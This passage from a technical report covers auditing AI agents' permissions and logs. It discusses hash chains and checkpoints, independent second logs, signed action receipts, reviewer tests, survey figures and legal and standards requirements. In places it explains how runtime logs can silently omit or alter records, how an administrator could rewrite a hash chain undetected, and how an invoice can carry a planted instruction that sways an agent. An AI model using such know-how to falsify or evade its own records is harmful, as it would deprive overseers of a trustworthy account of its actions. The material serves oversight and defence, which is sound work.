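The runtime around the model keeps a better log, but usually there is no second log to compare it with. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited 16 agent frameworks and found that the runtime was the only writer of the log in all of them. Such logs can have gaps even when nobody means to hide anything. In 19 of 28 runs, the coding agent SWE-agent rejected a reply from its model, for instance because the reply contained several tool calls at once. It recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, and the saved records looked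 complete.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal such problems. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, then asked models and people which records had been altered. The best model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% and 10%.

A second log worked far better. The researchers stored it where the runtime couldn't write to it, and used it to record the traffic between the runtime and the model and every process the agent started. They checked each log against the other and found 64 of 66 alterations in a new set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tasks were short coding jobs, so the exact rate may not carry over to other work.

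The second log has to cover actions as well as messages. In another experiment, the researchers changed a failing test result into a passing one before the model saw it, so the message log contained the same false result as the runtime's record. The process log exposed the change in all 11 runs because it contained the failed test's exit code.

For the invoice agent, the token issuer and the three target systems can serve as second writers. Silverlock's activity log likewise collects its events from the enforcement points, because an attacker who influences a model's actions can also influence its account of them. Each component should send its entries straight to a separate store, where the people who run the agent and the manifest can't change them.

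### A chain of three entries

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. The program that writes the log computes each entry's hash from the entry's content together with the previous entry's hash:

hash of entry n = H(content of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Here is the history of G1 as a chain, with invented hashes.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 April, 16:45: Brandt approves G1 until 11:00 | None | 7c1e… |
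| 2 | 2 April, 09:00: G1 becomes active | 7c1e… | b803… |
| 3 | 2 April, 10:05: Marques records that she revoked G1 at 09:41 | b803… | 52fa… |

If someone changes "11:00" to "10:00" in entry 1, that entry's hash changes to, say, 1d90…, but entry 2 still refers to 7c1e…, so the chain breaks there. If someone deletes entry 2, entry 3 refers to a hash that no remaining entry has.

An administrator who controls the whole log can get around this by changing entry 1 and recomputing every hash after it. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because the first two entries still form a valid chain. To detect either change, the auditor needs a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash with a trusted timestamp, held by someone outside the administrator's control. If the company sends its latest hash to an outside timestamp service every 15 minutes, the service receives 52fa… at 10:15. If the administrator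 later changes or deletes any of the three entries, the chain will no longer have that hash at entry 3. But the administrator could still change entry 3 undetected between 10:05 and 10:15, so the protection depends on how often the company sends a hash.

*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) gives rules for interpreting the comparison. A chain that has grown since the checkpoint is acceptable if the old hash is still in its original place. If nobody supplies a checkpoint, the auditor must report that the end of the log may be missing, because a shortened chain looks exactly like a complete one.

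A company that keeps its own checkpoints could also show different auditors different versions of its history. The June 2026 internet standard *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes an outside service that guards against this. The service adds signed statements to an append-only log and returns proof of registration. Auditors can then check that they all see the same history. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) instead commits the hashes of a local chain to a blockchain at intervals.

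None of this shows that the entries were true or complete when they were recorded. If Marques had typed 09:31 by mistake, the chain and the checkpoint would have preserved the wrong time. Dai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding a hash chain to the log of aider, another coding agent. They made the runtime omit the model's reply in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in 14 others, and the chain passed verification in all 28.

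In Zhao's example, a firm's agent log lists three emails with attachments and has valid signatures and hashes, but the mail gateway recorded four such emails from the agent's account. Zhao proves that signatures and checkpoints on the agent's own log can't establish completeness, because an omitted action changes none of them. Instead, the auditor has to match every entry in the agent's log to one in an independent log, and every entry in the independent log to one in the agent's. Even then, the unmatched gateway entry doesn't show who sent the email, since a person may have used the account.

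Missing entries are easier to spot if the organisation decides in advance which ones must exist. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) makes this argument for evaluations of agents, and *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) offers a suitable measure:

completeness = expected records found ÷ expected records

For each finished task, the company might expect six records: an approval, a start, a closing entry, and a later refusal from each of the three systems. If the document store's refusal is missing, completeness is five out of six, or 83%. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* also requires a record when a system blocks an action or the agent abandons it. Without these records, an auditor couldn't tell a blocked action from a missing log entry.

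### Receipts for single actions

An action receipt is a signed record of one action or decision that an auditor can check without access to the system that issued it. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a format that records who made the decision, the tool or resource, the result and the time. UT Austin's lecture adds what a person approved beforehand and what changed afterwards. For the mismatch list, the receipt would include the identifier of the message that appeared in finance-recon.

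A valid receipt proves only that the holder of a particular key issued the record and that nobody has changed it since. Toraman notes that it doesn't prove, for example, that a named person authorised the exact action beforehand or that the receiving system carried it out.

It also matters who signs the receipts. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) compares seven receipt schemes. In six, the agent, its platform or the operator's infrastructure signs, so a dishonest operator could sign false receipts. In Figuera's alternative, Sello, the service that receives the request signs the receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and then publishes it in a public log.

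A Sello receipt takes up only 467 bytes, and creating one took only about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop. The main obstacle to adoption is that outside services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A company could still set up its own databases to sign receipts with keys that the agent's operators don't hold.

Receipts can also be missing. An agent that never contacts a participating service generates none, and a log operator who returns only 10 of 20 receipts can still supply valid proof for each one returned.

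### What to leave out

Receipts that included prompts would spread suppliers' bank details, just as full prompt logs do. Toraman's draft forbids raw prompts and tool arguments in receipts, which record a hash of the arguments instead.

A hash doesn't hide a value that people can guess. Invoices below 10,000 euros have only a million possible amounts, counting in cents, and a computer can quickly hash all of them and find the match. Toraman recommends a keyed hash in such cases, because nobody can test guesses without the secret key. The company then has to keep the key for as long as an auditor might need to check the values.

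Deleting old data also poses a problem, because removing an entry breaks the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) encrypts sensitive content and clears it when its retention period ends, leaving the entry and its links in place. The remaining names, identifiers and times can still reveal who did what, so Toraman advises using identifiers that don't describe a person. This matters most before publishing entries to an outside log, where nobody can delete them later.

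### Four tests a reviewer can run

Protected records show what happened, but an organisation also has to test its controls before an incident. In the first test, the reviewer uses a finished task's token to send each system one harmless request, which every system should refuse. The same request must have succeeded while the task was open, because a mistyped address would also cause a refusal. Keeping real tokens for this test would create the risk it is meant to detect, so the reviewer should use a dummy task with access only to test data.

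The second test compares live credentials with open manifests. The list of credentials, including database accounts and long-lived keys, has to come from the token issuer and the target systems. A list compiled from the manifests would leave out the credentials the reviewer most needs to find. Any credential without an open manifest needs to be revoked promptly unless an owner can justify it.

For the third test, the reviewer revokes a dummy task's access, then sends each system a request every five seconds until that system refuses one. With the invoice agent's set-up, the messaging system should refuse at once, the document store within three minutes and the ledger within 15 minutes.

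A single trial can make a system look faster than it is. The document store's delay depends on when it last checked the token, so it might take ten seconds in one trial and nearly three minutes in the next. If the delay is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the longest of five trials will average two and a half minutes. The reviewer should therefore report the longest delay the settings allow as well as the longest one measured. At least one trial should take place at night to find out whether the officer on duty can carry out the revocation.

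The fourth test checks whether an investigator can reconstruct the agent's permissions at a past moment using the procedure in the previous section. A colleague records the true permissions at that moment and keeps the answer sealed. It is better to choose a task at random, and then a moment within it, than to choose a moment at random from the whole year. The invoice agent works for at most two hours a month, so for more than 99% of moments in the year the correct answer is that it had no permissions. It is also better to include some moments just before and after a change.

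Zhao suggests a harder version that has not yet been tried. The tester plants known violations, then removes some of the records and re-signs the shortened log. The investigator gets credit for recognising when the remaining evidence can't settle the question, and loses credit for reporting a violation that the evidence doesn't support.

### Measures worth reporting

The results of these tests can go into a short quarterly report. The figures below are fictional.

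| Measure | Calculation | Result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants with an end | Grants with a latest end ÷ all grants in force | 188 of 200 (94%) | An end date in 2099 counts |
| Leftover access | Time from the end of a task, or from a revocation, until every system refuses | Median 9 minutes; worst 26 days | The median hides a forgotten key |
| Credentials with no manifest | Live credentials that match no open manifest | 7; the oldest is 14 months old | The reviewer may have missed a system |
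| Reconstructions completed | Correct answers ÷ moments tested | 17 of 20; 2 undecidable, 1 wrong | The moments may have been easy |

The median and the worst leftover access usually have different causes. Nine minutes is the average calculated earlier for 15-minute tokens. A worst case of 26 days suggests a credential that the normal process didn't cover, such as a database password somebody created by hand. Shorter token lifetimes would not fix that problem.

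Of the three unsuccessful reconstructions, the wrong one is the most worrying because an investigator would have acted on it. The company can at least learn from an undecidable result which record to start keeping.

### How many tasks to test

If a fraction p of tasks leaves access open, the chance that n randomly chosen tasks all pass is

chance of no failures = (1 − p)^n

With a failure rate of 5%, the chance that 60 tasks all pass is 0.95^60, or 4.6%. A reviewer who finds no failures in 60 tasks can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 tasks without a failure, since 0.99^300 is 4.9%. If n tasks all pass, the upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n.

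If one of the 60 tasks fails, the upper limit rises to about 7.7%. A reviewer who wants to allow for one failure and still show a failure rate below 5% has to plan for 93 tasks.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer chooses tasks at random and that the tasks' results are largely independent. Sixty runs from one template will tend to pass or fail together, so they are weak evidence about other templates. The calculation also assumes that the test catches every failure. If the reviewer checks for altered records by reading them and catches about half, as the best model did in Dai and colleagues' experiment, finding none in 60 would only put the rate of altered records below about 10%.

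Software can compare every live credential with the manifests, so that test doesn't need a sample. Reconstructions need one because people have to do them. At two hours each, 60 reconstructions would take three working weeks and 300 would take 15. Most organisations will probably settle for the 5% limit for reconstructions, and test tasks that involve payments or sensitive data more heavily.

### Access reviews and continuous control

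In an access review, people check existing permissions and decide which to keep. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, part of its guidance on agentic AI, recommends combining these reviews with automated analysis.

An automated scan checks agents' roles for permissions that are too broad or unused. Staff review the findings every week, starting with the most severe, and turn them into change requests. Separate rules alert the security team in near real time when somebody changes an agent's permissions.

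In the formal review, people compare these findings with the agent's activity and record their decisions, any changes and who signed off. AWS recommends reviewing agents that can change production data more often than agents that only provide information. It warns against reviewing only once a year or using the same schedule for every agent, but it doesn't prescribe fixed intervals.

AWS considers both automated scans and human review necessary. Software can scan every role each day, which is useful because people can't examine hundreds of roles by hand often enough. People are still needed because software can't determine whether an unused permission is needed for next month's work or whether anyone expected a recent change.

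The guidance relies on CloudTrail Lake for long-term activity records. Since new customers can no longer use it, a company starting now has to keep those records elsewhere.

Continuous control mainly shortens the time before anybody notices a mistake. If reviews are quarterly and an excessive grant can appear on any day, it will exist for about 45 days on average before the next review. An alert can reduce that to minutes, and can also catch a grant as brief as the 20-minute one to the payroll table.

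To make alerts more useful, the software could check each change in access against the manifests and report only the changes that don't match a manifest. Invoice agents gain and lose access every time a task starts or ends, and a team alerted to every change will soon stop reading the alerts.

### What surveys report about current practice

In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals. Only 21% reported having a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. 11% reported automatically blocking actions that exceeded an agent's scope. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and restricting agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

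The 82% is the share of respondents who reported that they had already discovered unknown agents, though the Alliance wrote in its headline that enterprises "have" them. An organisation that searches thoroughly will discover more agents, so the figure may partly reflect how carefully respondents looked.

In a second Alliance survey, 29% of respondents were very confident they could rapidly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, and another 35% were moderately confident (Baron, 2026, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*). A third of respondents didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed, and 9% said rarely or never. The survey had 228 respondents in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*. Its sponsor, Aembit, sells access management for agents.

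Here too, the summary overstates the answers. It reports that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's, but that figure includes everyone except the 32% who said they could do so "very clearly". Some of the others may be able to do so fairly well. Similarly, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than necessary, but 53% agreed only "somewhat".

Incident figures vary even between the Cloud Security Alliance's own surveys. In the Token Security survey, 65% of respondents reported an incident related to AI agents in the past year. In another Alliance survey, 47% reported a security incident involving an AI agent. Differences in wording and respondents may explain the gap.

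Even with a random sample of 228, the 29% figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. These surveys didn't use random samples, so the uncertainty is larger. Their sponsors also benefit from alarming results. The most credible answers are probably from respondents who said they didn't know how often credentials change, since they had little to gain by pretending not to know.

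Even if accurate, the 21% figure doesn't measure how many organisations remove agents' access. A company may have a formal decommissioning process and still leave tokens working, or it may have no such process but use tokens that expire within minutes.

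## What laws, standards and official guidance require

As of December 2026, no major law or standard appears to require a permission manifest for AI agents. Several older rules require parts of one, but most were written to cover employees or ordinary software. Government advice specifically about agents comes closer to requiring that access end with the task, but little of it is binding.

Laws, standards and official guidance bind companies to different degrees. Legislation binds everyone it covers. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, binds companies through their contracts with banks and card brands. ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, binds only organisations that seek certification or promise a customer that they will follow it. Official guidance usually binds nobody outside the issuing government, though a court or an insurer might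 treat it as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes ranking job applicants but not matching invoices, so the company would take on these duties if it used similar software to recruit staff.

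Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers (the companies that develop these systems) to keep the resulting logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers (the organisations that use the systems). Each must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

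These articles require a record of events, but not of permissions. Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system operates. A new grant of permission could be a relevant event, for instance if an administrator gave a recruitment agent a tool for rejecting applicants without review. But the Act doesn't list access rights among the things to record. It prescribes the contents of a log only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. That log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

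The duty to keep logs also covers only logs that the high-risk system generates automatically. If the invoice agent were high-risk, its runtime's record of the 09:45 ledger read would be covered. Brandt's approval and Marques's revocation probably would not, because people entered them in a separate database. The company could therefore comply with Article 26(6) and still be unable to tell whether the read was authorised.

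The six-month minimum can also be too short. A company that deletes log entries after six months would delete an entry from 2 April on 2 October, so it could not show that entry to an auditor in November.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it, and Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Neither article mentions credentials. If the company stopped the agent but left its token valid, anyone with a copy of the token could still use it.

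None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Act came into force in August 2024, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and toys.

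### Access limits in data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts which personal data an agent may access. Article 25(2) requires an organisation to ensure that, by default, it processes only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The duty covers how much data the organisation collects, how long it stores them and how accessible they are.

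Some of the company's suppliers may be sole traders, whose bank details are personal data. If so, the law is one reason to limit G2 to the March folder and to end it once the agent has matched the March invoices and no longer needs those details. The regulation sets no deadline for ending access, so a regulator would have to judge whether 11 minutes of leftover access was acceptable, though a token that worked until the next quarterly review would be much harder to defend.

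### Controls written for accounts

Many organisations already follow a catalogue of security controls. The largest is SP 800-53, from the US standards agency NIST. US federal agencies, and many contractors that run systems for them, must apply a baseline set of its controls to those systems. It is voluntary for everyone else. PCI DSS covers companies that store, process or transmit payment card data, so it would apply to the invoice agent only if the ledger held card numbers.

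| Control | What it requires | Whom it has in mind | What it misses for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, AC-2(2) | Remove or disable temporary and emergency accounts automatically after a set period | Mostly people who need access for a short time | Tokens issued through a permanent account |
| SP 800-53, AC-6(7) | Review users' privileges at set intervals and remove those they don't need | Roles and classes of users | A task that starts and ends between two reviews |
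| SP 800-53, AU-9 | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion | Anyone who might tamper with them | The history of approvals, unless the organisation treats it as a log |
| ISO 27001, A.5.18 | Grant, review, change and remove access rights under the organisation's own policy | Mostly employees who join, change jobs or leave | Whatever the policy leaves out |
| PCI DSS, 7.2.5 and 7.2.5.1 | Give application and system accounts the least privilege they need, and review it periodically | Software | An end date for each task |
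| PCI DSS, 10.5.1 | Keep logs for 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available | Anyone whose actions the systems log | The purpose and end condition of a grant |

SP 800-53 lets each agency set most of the numbers, including how long a temporary account may last. An agency could comply by choosing either two hours or 90 days. Even with a two-hour limit, the account would stay open after an agent finished early.

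A bigger gap is that the automatic removal applies to accounts. The invoice agent would probably have one permanent service account and receive short-lived tokens through it. SP 800-53 requires agencies to manage and review service accounts, but AC-2(2) doesn't require removing them. An agency could therefore satisfy the control while its agent kept standing access.

A neighbouring control, AC-2(3), requires an organisation to disable accounts that have expired or are "no longer associated with a user or individual". If the manifest names Okafor as the individual behind the agent's account, the organisation must disable the account when she leaves unless somebody takes it over. AC-2(4) requires automatic logging whenever somebody creates, changes, enables, disables or removes an account. The resulting account history might not show a change to a single grant within an account.

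PCI DSS has the clearest rules for software. Its requirements for application and system accounts became mandatory on 31 March 2025. A company decides how often to review these accounts based on its own risk analysis, but it must review people's accounts at least every six months. It must also log new accounts and raised privileges, and keep those logs for 12 months. This comes closer to a compulsory history of permissions than anything in the AI Act.

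Under ISO 27001, much depends on the organisation's own policy. If the policy ends an agent's access when its ticket closes, an auditor can check whether that happens, but an agent with permanent access might pass an audit if the policy mentions only employees. The companion guidance, ISO 27002, recommends considering end dates for temporary access and keeping a record of changes to users' access rights. These recommendations are aimed at temporary staff and people changing jobs, but the same record would be useful for agents.

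### The joint guidance of May 2026

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is advice, with a disclaimer that the material is general in nature, but it comes closer than any other official text to describing a permission manifest. In an appendix on what organisations should have in place before they use agents, the agencies recommend limiting access to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed. They also recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that "expire when the job is complete", and revoking raised privileges as soon as a sub-task finishes. They don't explain the hard part, which is how a system would detect that the job is complete.

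Their ban on unapproved delegation "without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains" is ambiguous. Read literally, it would let an agent delegate without approval as long as the agent set a timer and recorded the grant. The safer reading is that every delegation needs an approval, a timer and a record, and a company that adopts the rule should word it to say so.

The agencies don't say how often to compare the registry of agents with the live agents. They advise logging every change to an agent's identity or privileges and auditing those changes regularly. An organisation that logged and audited changes from an agent's first day would have most of the change history an investigator needs, if it kept the entries. The agencies set no retention period, but they do recommend denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

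The agencies address some of these recommendations to developers and others to the organisations that operate agents. For example, the recommendation on delegation is for developers and vendors, while the one on logging privilege changes is for vendors and operators. A company that buys an agent can't build the delegation recommendation into it, so it should ask for this in the purchase contract.

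The guidance also recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this advises against using the invoice agent at all, since it reads suppliers' bank details. That seems too cautious for an agent that can't change or pay anything, but a company that departs from the advice should record why.

### What NIST has published about agents

In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at NIST asked the public what a project on agents' identity and permissions should cover, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, how to issue and revoke its keys, how to handle authority that a person delegates to it, and how to make its logs tamper-proof. The paper sets no rules, and it covers only agents inside an organisation, leaving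 agents from untrusted outside sources for later. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with working examples. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses.

In August, NIST drew on those comments in *Back to the Future*, which warns against sharing credentials with agents, giving them long-lived keys or broad access, and relying too much on human approval. It argues that short-lived agents should have short-lived credentials and permissions. It also recommends tokens that work only with a secret key held by the rightful user. If the invoice agent had used such a token, the copy in its debug log would have been useless to anyone without the key.

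On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The guidelines recommend how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). They aren't specific to agents, but they concern problems like the delays between Marques's revocation and the last system's refusal. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the August series with a post on design principles.

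An executive order of 29 September 2026 instructs US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The newest titles therefore use that term for ordinary AI systems, which matters when searching for later documents.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also suit deployers. The practices include collecting and retaining evidence, shutting down undesired activity, and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work.

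The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits, without instruction from the operator or an attacker. The PocketOS deletion would probably qualify. The invoice agent's attempt to post a bank account number wouldn't qualify if an attacker had planted the instruction in an invoice. A manifest makes the definition easier to apply because it puts the limits in writing.

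The most important document for US agencies would be a NIST overlay adapting the SP 800-53 catalogue of controls to AI agents, but it is not yet available. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists one overlay for single agents and one for systems of several agents. Such an overlay could settle, for instance, whether an agent's access for one task should count as a temporary account. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) puts agents last in a planned series of five publications, all due to be final in 2027. In late October 2026, the project's page offered an outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents.

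### Australia's addendum and Singapore's framework

On 4 June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the federal government on its use of technology, published the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* (DTA 2026). The addendum describes itself as best-practice guidance, but also states that government agencies exploring, developing or using AI agents are expected to apply it. This expectation does not apply to private companies.

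The addendum distinguishes what agencies "must" do from what they "should" do. DTA's *Whole of AI lifecycle* requires them to assign responsibility for agents and human accountability for the agents' decisions. DTA's *Monitor* requires continuous monitoring of individual agents, and DTA's *Decommission* extends an existing duty to shut systems down securely so that it covers individual agents. The advice on scope is weaker. Under DTA's *Integrate*, agencies should select suitable tools, which may include giving agents only the tools they need, setting clear permissions and execution limits, and logging activity across agents and tools.

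An Australian agency therefore has a firmer duty to shut an agent down than to narrow its access beforehand. DTA warns that late decommissioning can leave "lingering access", and recommends monitoring changes in authorisations. But the duty to decommission an agent arises only when its service ends. If the invoice agent runs every month for three years, that duty doesn't by itself remove its access after each run.

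Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 for any organisation that deploys agents. The framework recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, and its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department. As a rule, people shouldn't be able to authorise an agent to do what they may not do themselves. Including the sponsor's authority when calculating a task's ceiling applies the same restriction. The framework also recommends recording delegations of authority.

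### How long to keep the records

Keeping permission records for a long time helps investigators, but the GDPR forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. These records contain personal data even when the agent's task has nothing to do with people. The invoice manifest includes Okafor's and Brandt's names, the revocation includes Marques's, and a saved prompt may include a sole trader's bank details.

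The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply where data-protection law provides otherwise. Where it does apply, it is a legal obligation, so the GDPR allows a company to keep the required data and refuse requests to erase them. A contract that requires PCI DSS doesn't create such an obligation, so the company would usually have to rely on its legitimate interest in security and show that keeping names for 12 months is proportionate.

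The GDPR also gives organisations a reason to keep some records, since they must be able to demonstrate that they complied with its principles. The manifest is useful evidence for a company that claims its agent could read only what it needed.

It is better to set a separate retention period for each kind of record, because a single period would either destroy the permission history too early or keep bank details too long. A plan for the invoice agent could look like this, with illustrative periods.

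| Record | Personal data it may contain | Kept for | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest versions, approvals and revocations | Names of the sponsor, approver and officer | 24 months, with codes in place of names after 12 | Needed to interpret every log |
| Action logs | Account names, some supplier names | 13 months | Covers an annual audit |
| Tool definitions, group memberships, token identifiers | Little | 13 months | Needed to reconstruct usable permissions |
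| Debug logs and invoice text held by the runtime | Bank details | 7 days | Needed only to find faults |

The company should keep the manifest's history for at least as long as it keeps any log that the history helps explain. If it deleted the history after six months and the action logs after 12, then for six months it could see that an agent had read a ledger at 09:45 but could not tell whether anyone had authorised the access.

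Replacing names with codes reduces the harm if the records leak, but they are still personal data and need a deletion date as long as the company keeps the list that links codes to people. The company can clear expired content without breaking a hash chain, as described earlier. If a dispute begins before the deletion date, the company should suspend deletion for the affected task and let the other records expire as planned.

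### Binding duties and advice compared

The first five rows list duties that bind the organisations named, by law, contract or certification. The sixth is a government's instruction to its own agencies, and the rest are advice or work in progress.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 | Scope | Expiry and revocation | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations that process personal data under EU law | Applies | Only data necessary for each purpose | No fixed deadline | No longer than necessary, but enough to show compliance |
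| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No rule on access rights | No rule on access rights | Events, for at least six months |
| SP 800-53 | US federal agencies and many of their contractors | Applies | Least privilege | Temporary accounts end after a set period | Protected logs; each agency sets the period |
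| PCI DSS | Companies that handle card data, by contract | Applies | Least privilege, including for software | Periodic review of system accounts | 12 months, the latest three immediately available |
| ISO 27001 | Organisations that seek certification or promise to comply | Applies | The organisation's own policy | The organisation's own policy | Protected logs; no fixed period |
| Australian addendum (DTA) | Australian government agencies, which are expected to apply it | Published June 2026 | Only necessary tools ("should") | Secure decommissioning ("must") | Continuous monitoring ("must"); audit logs ("should") |
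| Joint guidance (Australian Signals Directorate and partners) | Nobody | Published May 2026 | Exact resources, operations and timeframes | Credentials end with the job; delegations have timers | Privilege changes and chains of grants; no fixed period |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody | Published January 2026 | Minimum tools and data; no more than the user's own authority | No fixed deadline | Delegations |
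| Concept paper (Booth and colleagues) | Nobody | Draft; comments closed in April 2026 | Asks how to set least privilege | Asks how to revoke keys | Asks how to make logs tamper-proof |
| Incident practices (NIST, NSA and CISA) | Nobody | Published October 2026 | Technical controls | Shut down undesired activity | Collect and retain evidence |
| Overlays for agents (NIST) | Nobody yet | Planned; no draft listed in October 2026 | To be decided | To be decided | To be decided |
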